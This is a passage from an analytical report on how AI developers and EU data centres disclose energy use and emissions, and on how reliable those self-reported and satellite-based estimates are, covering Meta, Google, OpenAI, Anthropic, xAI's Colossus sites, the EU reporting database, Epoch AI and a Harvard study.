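Even close agreement with developers' figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of those figures are also estimates, often calculated from the same inputs of hours, rated power and grid averages. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the *Hugging Carbon* estimate is 8,176 tonnes and the disclosed figure is 8,930. As far as anyone outside Meta can tell, neither is based on metered energy use. The 292 models also include many variants of the same few families, so they are not independent tests.

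The emissions are concentrated in a few models. *Hugging Carbon* puts the total for the 5,227 popular models at about 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000, and Llama 3.1 405B accounts for around 15% of that. Even if every small developer filled in the emissions field correctly, the public would still know little about the industry's training emissions unless the few companies with very large training runs also did so.

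### What the largest developers publish

| Company | Figures for a training run | Company-wide emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | GPU-hours and emissions for Llama models | Published |
| Google | None for Gemini; emissions for its open Gemma models | Published |
| OpenAI | None | Not published as of August 2026 |
| Anthropic | None | Not published as of August 2026 |
| xAI | None | None in SpaceX's share-sale filing |

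Meta's best-known emissions figure is 11,390 tonnes on a location-based count and about zero on a market-based count, which credits the company for the clean power it buys. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* lists it under Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. Luccioni and colleagues give the same number for the whole Llama 3 family. That must be right, because the 405-billion-parameter model alone accounts for 8,930 tonnes and Meta reported only 1,900 for an earlier 70-billion-parameter version. A customer who used 11,390 tonnes as the footprint of Llama 3.3 would overstate it several times over.

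For Llama 4, Meta reported 1,999 tonnes of CO2 equivalent under location-based accounting and again zero under market-based accounting. Training emissions appear to have fallen by more than 80% from the previous generation. But the figures leave out experiments and any models Meta trained and never released, so they don't show whether the company used less electricity on AI development. The disclosures are still useful because Meta also reports GPU-hours, from which outsiders can estimate energy use. At the chips' rated power, the GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B imply 21.6 GWh for the chips alone.

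Google has published the energy use, emissions and water use of a typical Gemini text prompt, but no figure for training the model. It can calculate training emissions, since it reported 1,247.61 tonnes for the Gemma family. The per-prompt figures don't replace a training figure. As Wan and colleagues point out about such disclosures, a reader would also need the number of prompts to work out a total, and most companies don't publish that either.

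Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all report company-wide emissions, which are rising because of data centres, but even a very large training run can be too small to notice in those totals. The 11,390 tonnes for Meta's Llama family would be less than 0.1% of Alphabet's location-based emissions from purchased energy in 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish even company-wide totals, which could hide the figure for an individual training run. *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026), a Bloomberg article, reported in August that neither company had disclosed its emissions, published a sustainability report or made a net-zero pledge. Anthropic told Bloomberg it was working with Watershed, a carbon accounting firm, to measure its company-wide footprint. OpenAI said it was coordinating with its data centre partners and had a sustainability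 steering committee. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, did not respond.

### What the stock-market filings contain

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States first files a registration statement, known as an S-1, describing its business and risks. SpaceX's original S-1 did not mention climate change. The company later amended it to add water scarcity as a risk, but the amended filing still did not address emissions. xAI's Colossus data centres near Memphis run on gas turbines.

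Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* reports on risks disclosed in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October. The company warns that hotter weather could raise the power and water its data centres need, that public controversy could slow its access to electricity, and that some investors may stay away if they find its environmental policies inadequate. Raimonde reports no figures for electricity, water or emissions from the filing. Worland's *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes a company that is relying on gas for its coming data centres and says little about what that means for the climate.

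Most of the compute figures in Anthropic's IPO filing are in dollars. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, about 55% of its revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045 as Electricity Costs* (2026). The public version blacks out the total of the company's future commitments, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts at roughly $800 billion.

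Spending is a poor guide to electricity use. If an outsider guesses that Anthropic paid $2 per chip-hour, the half-year's spending would buy about 4.5 billion chip-hours. At 700 watts per chip, with the same allowances for servers and cooling as in the Olmo 3 study, those would use about 6.5 TWh. A price of $4 per chip-hour would halve the estimate. Neither estimate separates training from everyday use by customers, and Anthropic uses several kinds of chip with different prices and power ratings.

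A California law, SB 253, may soon produce better numbers. It requires companies that do business in the state and have over $1 billion in revenue to report their emissions, including those outside California. It was due to start applying in November 2026. The first reports cover only direct emissions (Scope 1) and emissions from purchased energy (Scope 2). Supply-chain emissions (Scope 3) are expected to follow in 2027.

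This order matters for AI developers because, as Raimonde and Maxwell explain, OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity and may be able to class the emissions as part of their supply chain. A developer that rents a steady 100 MW on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour causes about 350,000 tonnes of emissions a year, and it could leave all of it out of its first report. SpaceX would normally count emissions from turbines it owns and runs as direct. Anthropic also buys capacity at Colossus, and *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* notes that accountants have not settled how to assign emissions from on-site power to customers. The law requires company totals, so none of these reports would have to mention a training run.

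### Why companies hold back

Commercial secrecy is the strongest reason for not disclosing training figures. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may see their computing power as a competitive advantage and therefore deliberately withhold information about it. A rival that knew a model's exact compute and energy could infer something about how efficiently the developer trains. The argument is much weaker for rounded figures. Outsiders already publish estimates of the compute behind leading models, so a developer that confirmed the order of magnitude would probably reveal little. The EU's form already uses that level of detail for national authorities.

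*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* argues that disclosure is in companies' own interests. It cites research finding that outside benchmarks overstate the energy of everyday use by 4 to 20 times because they miss the efficiencies of running a model at scale. A provider that published its own figures would look better, and so would its customers' emissions reports. This is a good argument for publishing energy per prompt, as Google has done, but it doesn't apply as easily to training. The usual shortcuts for estimating training tend to give figures that are too low when they omit servers, experiments or failed runs, so a full account could make a developer look worse than the estimates do.

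The same framework advises customers of heavily used models to ask for data on everyday use first, because that is likely to be the larger share of emissions over the model's life and the part they can do most to reduce. The split between training and use is uncertain because no leading developer publishes how many tokens a model will process before it is retired. In the framework's example of a company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model, training makes up between 32% and 56% of the footprint, depending on that number.

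Developers that rent their chips often don't have the electricity data, but that is no reason to withhold the GPU-hours on their bills. The lack of an agreed method for measuring emissions doesn't justify withholding data either. Maura Hodge of the accounting firm KPMG was right to tell Raimonde and Maxwell that "there's not a standardized way to measure those emissions yet", but Meta and the institute behind Olmo 3 published their inputs so that readers can apply whichever method they prefer.

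Some of the companies that declined to take part in the Index gave more practical reasons. One said its staff were too busy, and another said it doesn't consider itself an AI developer. A third argued that this kind of transparency is not appropriate for a company that sells to businesses, but the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses.

Perhaps the simplest explanation for limited disclosure is that few people with influence are asking for more. Funds with an environmental or social focus took in about $485 billion in 2021 and lost $82 billion in 2025, and American regulators have moved to end climate disclosure rules. If neither the law nor shareholders require a company to discuss a risk, "what incentive do I really have to talk about it?" asked Todd Cort, who teaches sustainability at Yale. The wide spread of scores in the Index supports his point.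 IBM and OpenAI face much the same American rules, yet one scored 100% on compute and the other scored zero, so the companies' own choices must explain much of the difference.

When companies withhold training figures, other people's guesses fill the gap, and companies may underestimate the harm this does. Luccioni and colleagues traced the claim that training an AI model emits as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes to a 2019 study. The study's figure of 284 tonnes was for an unusually compute-intensive automated search for a better model design. The smallest training job in the same study emitted 11.8 kilograms, about 24,000 times less. Journalists applied the 284-tonne figure to AI training in general, but it was far too high for most models in 2019 and is now far too low for the largest.

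The common figure of 3 watt-hours per chatbot query has an even weaker basis. In 2023 Alphabet's chairman remarked that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search, and somebody multiplied Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 watt-hours per search by ten. Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 repeated the 3 watt-hours or the tenfold comparison, while only 5 called for caution or transparency. The researchers suspect that exaggerated estimates make companies even less willing to publish. A developer can break this cycle only by releasing its own figures, with enough detail on the method for others to believe them.

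## How good were the figures when the EU collected them from data centres?

AI developers can mostly choose what they publish, but since 2024 the larger data centres in the EU have had to file energy and water figures with a European database. Operators take the readings themselves, so the database is a large-scale test of self-reported figures. The consultancy EY and two research institutes, the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT) and Borderstep in Germany, checked the first round of filings in the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025).

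About a third of the EU's data centres reported figures. Most individual entries look reasonable, but a few very large errors distort some of the published averages.

### Who had to file

The first round covered 2023. Operators of data centres above the 500-kilowatt (kW) threshold had until 15 September 2024 to file, either through a national scheme or directly with the EU.

Under the European Commission's 2024 regulation, operators that could not gather certain figures for technical reasons could leave them out of the first round if they explained why. These included total energy, IT energy, water, reused heat and renewable energy, which are all the inputs to PUE, WUE, ERF and REF, so an operator could comply without supplying the data needed to calculate any of the four ratios. For the first two rounds, colocation operators could also give partial data on their tenants' servers and storage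 if they estimated how much of the floor area the data covered.

The consultants did not see the complete filings, because the regulation makes each site's figures confidential. The Commission gave them selected fields, with no names and no location more precise than the country. They could check a site's entries against one another but not against its electricity bills.

### How many filed

By 20 June 2025, nine months after the deadline, the database held usable filings from 770 data centres.

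| Country | Estimated data centres | Filed | Share | Filed and known to be above 500 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 262 |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 114 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 39 |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% | 37 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 18 |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% | 7 |
| Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia | 173 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% | 608 |

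Estonia sent figures for three sites as ranges, so the consultants left them out. Germany and France together supplied 61% of all filings.

The 35% is rough because nobody knows how many data centres the EU has. No national government could supply a full count of its own. The consultants relied mainly on Data Center Map, a website where operators list their sites voluntarily, and adjusted its numbers with help from trade associations. An example elsewhere in their report uses a different directory's count of 529 German sites, which would make Germany's share 63%.

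Both the 770 and the 2,199 include sites that had no duty to file under EU rules. Some of the smaller filers are in Germany, where national law requires sites of 300 kW or more to report, and other sites did not state their size. If all 2,199 data centres were above the EU threshold, 28% of them filed. If only half were, 55% of those filed. In their conclusion, the consultants call the 35% a share of "eligible" data centres, but neither number is limited to eligible sites.

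### Why so many are missing

Some of the gaps came from governments. Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late, and Ireland struggled to set up a system to collect it. Operators also had trouble with the software, especially when they uploaded data for several sites at once. At a workshop in March 2025, 75% of the 71 people who answered a poll called the reporting scheme difficult or fairly difficult. The European Commission's current user manual and reporting guide date from 3 September 2025, almost four months after the deadline for the second round.

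The consultants emphasised colocation sites, which made up 54% of those that filed. Contracts often forbid landlords from sharing data about their tenants' servers, and a building with dozens of tenants may have no combined record of what they run.

This explains missing figures on server capacity well, but it explains missing energy figures less well, because the landlord normally owns the uninterruptible power supply, where the IT meter sits, and pays the utility bill for the whole site. It explains even less why an operator would file nothing in a round that allowed partial answers.

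Some operators may have seen little risk in ignoring the deadline. The Green Web Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for a fossil-free internet, reported in *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* that it knew of no consequences for failing to file. The consultants mention that some national schemes include penalties.

Confidentiality is another obstacle. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* calls it the most notable problem the reporting rules have caused. Operators have some reason to worry, because the regulation hides breakdowns by type and size if fewer than three sites are in a category but sets no such minimum for national totals. Croatia, Hungary, Latvia and Malta each had one filing, so anyone who knows which site filed can read its power, energy and PUE from the consultants' national figures.

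### What counted as a valid entry

The consultants report that 96.9% of the entries for total energy were valid, as were 96.3% for IT energy and 90.6% for water. An entry counted as valid as long as the operator filled in the field and did not enter zero where zero would make no sense, so an entry of 500 GWh for a site that used 5 GWh would have been valid.

Zeros are harder to interpret than blanks. Roughly 700 sites had a valid entry for water, but the consultants calculated a WUE for only 458 because they excluded sites that reported zero. Some of these sites probably cool with air and use almost no water. At others, operators may have entered zero because they had no reading, and the database doesn't distinguish the two cases.

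### Do the figures fit together?

The most energy a site's IT equipment can use in a year is its installed IT power multiplied by 8,760 hours. Dividing the reported IT energy by that maximum gives the average load as a share of capacity. The published averages are enough to try this for the whole database.

| | Installed IT power | Energy at full power all year | Reported IT energy | Implied load |
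|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17,075 kW | 149.6 GWh | 15.5 GWh | 10% |
| Median | 1,287 kW | 11.3 GWh | 5.4 GWh | 48% |

The medians imply a load of 48% for a mid-range site, which is believable, but 10% is too low to be believable for the sector as a whole. The problem is probably in the power entries, because the mean installed power is 13 times the median, while the mean IT energy is only about three times its median.

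An outside figure supports this. About 723 sites, a third of those in the EU, gave their installed power, and at a mean of 17,075 kW their total would be 12.3 GW. That cannot be right, because the industry's own association put the IT capacity of all Europe's data centres at 10.5 GW in 2023, according to Enlit's *Europe’s data centres industry on brink of unprecedented expansion*.

Mistakes in units could easily produce such a result. If the operator of a 2 MW site typed its power in watts, the database would record 2,000,000 kW, or 2 GW. Four or five such entries would be enough to raise the total from 3.7 GW to 12.3 GW. An annex to the European Commission's report gives the total as 3.7 GW, so the consultants apparently removed or corrected the worst entries there. However, they left the mean of 17,075 kW in their main table of results.

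The corrected totals still contain oddities. France has 35% of the reported power but only 17% of the reported energy. French operators may have many half-empty halls, and the regulation lets an operator that cannot determine its installed power report the most the building could support. A large error may also have survived. In Greece, the reported energy is more than twice what the reported equipment could use in a year, probably because all six sites reported their energy but only four reported their power. Dutch sites account for 22% of the water but 4% of the energy. A ratio of two national totals may combine figures from different sets of sites.

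The only site that filed in Croatia reported 0.88 MW of installed IT power and 7.71 GWh of total energy, which is 0.88 MW multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year. This could be a coincidence, but the operator may well have calculated the figure that way instead of reading a meter.

### The consultants' own tests

The consultants first checked pairs of entries in which one cannot exceed the other. For example, 99.1% of sites passed the test that IT energy be no more than total energy. Some of the checks were too weak to catch many errors. One required only that a site's yearly energy in kilowatt-hours be at least its installed power in kilowatts, which any site meets after an hour at full power. The hypothetical 2 MW site that entered its power in watts would pass if it used 8 GWh in a year, because 8,000,000 kWh is more than the 2,000,000 entered as kilowatts.

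A second set of tests checked values against ranges and found many more problems. The most revealing measure was full-load hours, which is a year's energy divided by installed power. The same 2 MW site would appear to have 4 full-load hours in a year, when the true figure was 4,000.

| Test | Sites that passed | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Power per square metre of computer room | 88.4% | Zero, or far too low |
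| Full-load hours | 68.7% | Below 50, or above 8,760 |
| PUE | 86.1% | Missing, or unrealistically high |
| WUE | 93.5% | Missing, or unrealistically high |
| Overall | 76.8% | |

One failed entry for power density was 0.0048 kW per square metre of computer room, about the draw of one LED bulb.

Only 68.7% of sites passed the test on full-load hours, so the overall result of 76.8% must follow a looser rule than passing every test. The consultants do not explain that rule. In their conclusion, they round the figure up and describe "around 80%" of the data as accurate and reliable. The tests can show that an entry is plausible, but not that it is accurate. For example, a site with a true PUE of 1.45 would pass all of them if its operator filed 1.25.

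Failing a test does not prove an error either. The consultants recommend reviewing any PUE below 1.05 or above 2.50, but they point out that a site in its first months may have started its cooling and charged its batteries before many servers arrived, so its PUE could be very high and still correct.

Sites reported drawing an average of 193,094 kWh a year from their backup generators, enough to run the average site for about 85 hours. This looks far too high, because power cuts in most of the EU are short and operators usually run their generators only for brief tests. People the consultants interviewed also said the figure was well out of line with reality. Yet 98.8% of the entries passed the test for this field, which required only that generators supply no more than a fifth of a site's energy, the equivalent of running on diesel for 73 days a year.

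Automatic checks could have let operators correct many of these mistakes as they typed. Some national platforms reject impossible values, but the EU's own software had no automatic checks in the first round. The consultants recommended adding them, with warnings for entries outside the usual range.

### Which sites an average includes

The headline PUE of 1.36 is an average weighted by total energy, as the regulation prescribes, so large sites count for much more than small ones. Sites above 10 MW averaged 1.21, and those between 500 kW and 1 MW averaged 1.64.

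The average PUE depends heavily on how it is calculated. For example, the hypothetical site from earlier sections, which uses 120 GWh in total and 100 GWh for IT, has a PUE of 1.20. A small site that uses 20 GWh in total and 10 GWh for IT has a PUE of 2.00. The simple average of the two is 1.60, the average weighted by total energy is 1.31, and combined total energy divided by combined IT energy is 1.27. In the EU data, dividing the mean total energy by the mean IT energy gives 1.28, while dividing the medians gives 1.48. A PUE of 1.36 is therefore a poor guide to the PUE of a typical site.

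Some averages also leave out every site that reported zero. Only 67 data centres reported reusing any heat. Among them, the share of energy reused was 23.5% according to the consultants' main text and 20.5% according to an annex, which wrongly labels it an average of all reporting data centres. The share across all the sites that filed was about 1.9%, roughly a tenth of the annex's figure.

About two-thirds of sites are missing from the data, which limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the comparison by size. The Green Web Foundation notes that the filings do not support large providers' descriptions of Europe's small data centres as hugely wasteful, with PUEs well above 2 or 3. That is true of the small sites that filed, but operators of badly run sites may be the least likely to have the meters or staff to file, and the foundation accepts that fuller disclosure could change the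 picture. The consultants suspect a similar effect among sites below 500 kW, which did slightly better than the next size up, perhaps because the more ambitious operators volunteered. This is only a guess, because 57 of those 101 sites were German and many of them were required to file.

### What the 87% renewable share rests on

The consultants calculated an average renewable energy factor of 0.87, almost twice the 45.3% share of renewables in the EU's electricity. They conclude that data centre operators are already leaders in sourcing renewable energy.

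Guarantees of origin (separate certificates) made up 70.37% of the claimed renewable energy, power purchase agreements (long-term contracts) 29.41% and on-site generation 0.22%. Out of every 100 kWh the sites used, they covered about 61 with certificates, 26 with contracts and 0.2 with on-site generation. They made no renewable claim for the remaining 13.

These certificates did not have to match the time or place of a site's electricity use, so the 87% is weak evidence about which power stations supplied the sites. At least half of the sites reported no long-term contracts.

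The average also leaves out sites that reported no renewable energy, so the share for all sites that filed must be lower than 87%. About 4% of sites, or roughly 30, claimed more renewable energy than the total energy they used.

Others repeat these figures without most of the caveats. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* applies the figure to all EU data centres in its title, though the text mentions that only about a third took part. *Energy-efficient data centres* (2026), by eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border and security databases, gives 1.36 as the average PUE for European data centres in 2024, but the figure describes 2023 and covers only the sites that filed.

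### The second round

Operators filed their 2024 figures in 2025. According to Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026), confidentiality concerns compromised this reporting round, and the release of the data renewed doubts about its quality. The Netherlands was the first member state to publish its figures.

A 2026 factsheet from eu-LISA gives EU averages that can be set against the first round.

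| Ratio | First round | Factsheet, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| REF | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| WUE (litres per kWh) | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| ERF, all sites | 0.019 | 0.02 |

The PUE and the share of reused heat are almost unchanged, but the water figure is 45% lower. Operators can't have replaced that much cooling equipment in a year or two. A different set of sites, a different treatment of zeros or the removal of a few bad entries would explain the fall more easily. Until the same sites have reported for several years under consistent rules, a change in one of these averages may only reflect a change in which sites reported.

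### An earlier test with volunteers

The EU had collected similar figures before, from operators that chose to join its Code of Conduct for Data Centres. *Trends in data centre energy consumption under the European Code of Conduct* (Bertoldi, Avgerinou and Castellazzi, 2017) analysed the energy data that operators had sent with their applications. By December 2016, 325 data centres had applied, and 289 of them had been approved and submitted complete energy data.

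The researchers could use the PUE of 268 sites. Of the other 21, three reported a PUE below 1.0, which is impossible, nine reported one above 3.0, and nine had missing data or other mistakes, such as total energy from one period and IT energy from another. About 7% of the entries were unusable, compared with 14% that failed the PUE test in the EU database. This difference may overstate how much better the volunteers' data were, because the researchers had already set aside incomplete applications and accepted PUEs up to 3.0.

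The volunteers' figures are more consistent with each other. Their mean rated IT load was 1,956 kW and their mean IT energy was 7,871 MWh, which implies an average load of 46% of the rated load, close to the 48% implied by the medians in the EU database. Very large errors don't seem to have distorted the means.

But many of the records covered less than a year, and the researchers scaled them up. A site that measured only January would miss the heavy summer cooling, so its PUE would look better than it was.

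Bertoldi and colleagues found an average PUE of 1.80. They report that the average declined "year after year" and take this as confirmation that voluntary approaches could be effective, but the yearly averages don't show a steady decline. The average was 1.86 for the sites that joined in 2009, 1.96 in 2010, 1.73 in 2011 and 1.90 in 2012. It then moved between 1.72 and 1.86 until 2015, and reached its lowest value, 1.64, in 2016.

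More importantly, each yearly average covers only the sites that joined that year, so it doesn't show whether earlier members improved. The two lowest averages come from the last two years, when newer cooling technology was available to everyone, so the averages might have fallen just as much without the code. To test whether joining helped, the researchers would have needed several years of readings from the same sites and a comparison with similar sites that did not join.

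It is also hard to tell how the volunteers compared with the rest of the industry. For 2013, the researchers cite one estimate of 2.53 for the average PUE of European data centres and another of 1.65 from an Uptime Institute survey, which was also self-reported. The volunteers who joined that year averaged 1.78, much better than the first figure but slightly worse than the second.

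## How far can outsiders check the figures?

For the largest data centres, outsiders have more evidence than the consultants who checked the EU's database had. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs cooling equipment, generators, permits, a grid connection and tens of thousands of chips, and most of these leave traces that an operator can't easily hide. Researchers can use these traces to estimate how much power a site could draw, but they learn much less about what the power is used for.

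| Source | What it measures | Lag | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Buildings, cooling units, generators, substations | Often months between detailed images | Power estimates can be off by 40% or more |
| Thermal images from drones | Whether equipment is running | Almost none | Cover one moment, not a year |
| Air and building permits | Planned generators, buildings and floor area | Usually ahead of construction | Plans change |
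| Grid-connection requests | Power the customer asks for | Often years ahead | Totals far above what developers will build |
| Utility meters | Electricity delivered | About a month | Accurate but confidential; omit power generated on site |
| Chip sales | Chips sold per quarter | Chips start work about a quarter later | Location unknown |
| Cloud providers' customer records | Chips and hours for each customer | Almost none | Confidential; hours don't give operations |

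### Permits, meters and sales records

Data centres normally need an air quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute uses permit applications to make a rough estimate of a site's peak power demand. The applications give the number and size of the generators, and operators often install enough to power the whole site at its peak. However, some of the largest AI sites have much less backup power than this.

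A permit can also understate what a company installs. The original permit for Colossus 1, xAI's first data centre in Memphis, covered 15 gas turbines. Aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centre projects.

Requests for grid connections, such as the 474 GW in Texas, are a poor guide to electricity use. The utility's meter is the best outside record of consumption, but utilities normally keep customers' readings confidential, and the meter misses power that the site generates itself. Cleanview puts the grid supply of Colossus 1 at 300 MW and its remaining turbines at about 198 MW, so the meter may cover only about 60% of the site's power capacity. Suppliers' accounts can fill part of the gap. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined a listed company that rents out gas turbines and found that about 400 MW of its 600 MW fleet served xAI.

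Outsiders can use chip sales to estimate the power demand of AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI added up the rated power of the AI chips that the main manufacturers had sold by 2025, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to allow for servers, networks, cooling and other equipment. The result was about 30 GW, and a multiplier of 2.0 would give 24 GW. The estimate is what the chips would need if all of them ran at their rated power, but some have probably not been installed yet or have already failed.

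Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated US data centre energy demand from equipment shipments and assumptions about how heavily the equipment is used. Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, calls this the best technical baseline for the country. But according to the Uptime Institute, the laboratory's upper estimate for 2025 is about 50% above its lower one.

Cloud providers' records would be the most useful evidence for checking a training run. A provider knows which customer reserved which chips and for how long, so it could quickly verify a developer's reported GPU-hours. It would still need the developer's logs to know which of those hours went into a particular model. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so no outside provider has records of its runs. No company seems to have published a comparison of a developer's figures with its cloud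 provider's records.

### How Epoch AI turns images into megawatts

Epoch AI's database of AI data centres is the most detailed public attempt to estimate capacity site by site. Staff find sites through news reports, company announcements and older databases, and sometimes by searching satellite images of a county mentioned in a news story. They look for a large building with rows of cooling units, a line of backup generators and a substation nearby, because a warehouse may look similar from above but does not need all three.

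The cooling equipment matters most. Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves as heat, so the equipment that removes the heat indicates how much power the servers can use. Epoch AI's staff identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans' diameter. A statistical model, built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts those features into cooling capacity. Two formulas follow:

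IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total site power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE (the site's total power capacity divided by its IT capacity) of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence, so its total for a site can't be used to check the PUE the operator reports.

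An image of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, showed seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. The two figures agree closely, but Epoch AI has found a true cooling capacity for only two sites. In other cases it compared the model with less certain values, such as estimates based on the number of chips, and the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of those values.

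Those percentages overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference values. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site it puts at 500 MW, that means an 80% chance that the true figure is between about 360 and 700 MW.

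Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI's staff analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook its air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW. They rejected the figure because it was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the model can't be used on them, although a single building may hold tens of thousands of chips.

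Converting power to computing capacity adds more uncertainty. If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it assumes that the owner installed the chips it had bought about three months earlier. It estimates the number of chips by dividing the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of server and network power. It then expresses their combined peak speed in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. The purchase figures are also estimates, and to avoid circular reasoning, Epoch AI leaves out those it derived from its work on data centres.

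On 3 December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Smaller sites account for much of the rest. Epoch AI explains that updates are irregular because they depend on new filings or images.

Other analysts would find it hard to repeat the work exactly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis sells its own satellite-based model to companies.

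### Comparing the estimates with company figures

Outside estimates cast doubt on the capacity claimed for Colossus 2, xAI's second site in the Memphis area. In January 2026 Musk announced that it was the industry's first gigawatt-scale training cluster and would reach 1.5 GW by April, according to Komersant's *Musk’s company is the first in the world*. Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images suggested the site had only about 350 MW of cooling. Epoch AI lists 239 MW of IT power for 13 January, less than a quarter of a gigawatt.

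xAI's owner, SpaceX, later gave figures in its share-sale filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Epoch AI quotes the filing's description of the first cluster at Colossus 2 as "approximately 110,000 GB200 processors, approximately 210 megawatts of compute power". The filing supports the sceptics. It does not independently confirm Epoch AI's 239 MW, however, because that number is the company's 210 MW multiplied by 1.14, the institute's usual allowance for networks and other IT equipment. The independent evidence is the cooling visible in an October 2025 image, which Epoch AI judged consistent with the filing.

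The filing also described an expansion with at least 220,000 more chips and over 400 MW of extra power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* compares three estimates for June 2026.

| Method | Estimated IT power |
|---|---|
| Chips (830 MW of servers × 1.14) | 946 MW |
| Cooling equipment | about 850 MW |
| Gas turbines | about 900 MW |

The estimates are within about 11% of one another, so the company had very probably completed the expansion. They also suggest that Musk missed his April target by a wide margin. Another Epoch AI table lists 1,246 MW for Colossus 2, and its page doesn't make clear whether the institute revised its estimate or the site grew. Anyone who quotes one of these numbers should give its date.

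Epoch AI's six sources for the OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, put each building's total power between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. None of these comparisons uses a metered reading, so they test how much power a site could draw, not how much electricity it used.

### The Harvard study of 403 data centres

To estimate electricity use, researchers also have to assume how hard each site runs. In a study published in *Nature Sustainability* on 16 November 2026, a Harvard-led team did this for 403 US hyperscale data centres, the very large sites that cloud companies run or rent.

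The researchers bought a list of 675 sites from Baxtel, a data centre information company. They located each building on a map, checked it against satellite images, and kept the 403 sites whose floor area they could establish. Baxtel had power capacities for 397 of these, and the researchers estimated the other six using a statistical model based on floor area, climate and region. The average site could draw 39.9 MW, including cooling.

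The method in Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, the June preprint of the study, then takes one line:

Electricity = capacity × 8,760 hours × average load

The energy estimate depends on an assumed average load. In the central case, 58% of capacity, the 403 sites used 82 TWh between May 2024 and April 2025, about 1.8% of all US electricity. The total would be 68 TWh at 48% and 99 TWh at 70%. The team had no meter readings, so it chose this range from engineering models of how operators size their equipment. The mid-range site in the EU database had a load of about 48% of its IT capacity, which would favour the lower end, but the two measures of capacity differ and many of the European sites are much smaller.

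Connecticut Public's *Data center climate emissions are worse than previously thought, Harvard study finds* (2026) quotes the study's lead author, Gianluca Guidi, as calling the result "a floor estimate". The estimate is probably too low for the whole country, since it omits 272 of the 675 sites. But the preprint explicitly avoids calling the total a lower bound, because the assumed load could be too high. The Harvard total is 56–82% of the roughly 120 TWh that the IEA's figures imply US hyperscale sites used in 2024, but this comparison doesn't settle whether the total is too low, because the IEA's number also comes from a model.

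*The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (Dominici, 2026) estimates the sites' emissions at 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a range of 21 to 31 million. The team assumed that each site draws on the power stations in its grid region in proportion to their output. About 54% of the electricity came from fossil fuels.

The June preprint had put emissions at about 45 million tonnes for the same 82 TWh. It probably applied the emissions rate of fuel-burning power stations to all the electricity, including the 46% from nuclear and renewable sources. A note in the preprint describes its rate for PJM, the grid that serves Virginia, as a "combustion" rate, and 54% of 45 million tonnes is 24 million, close to the published figure. The preprint also placed about 90% of the sites' demand in regions with dirtier power than the national average, compared with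 about a quarter in the published version. The November emissions figures are therefore the better ones to use, while the electricity estimate did not change.

Some news coverage also misread the comparison with earlier work. Connecticut Public reported in a headline that emissions are "worse than previously thought", but the older estimate of 10.5 million tonnes was for 2018. Most of the difference probably comes from the industry's growth since then.

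### How the study compares with company totals

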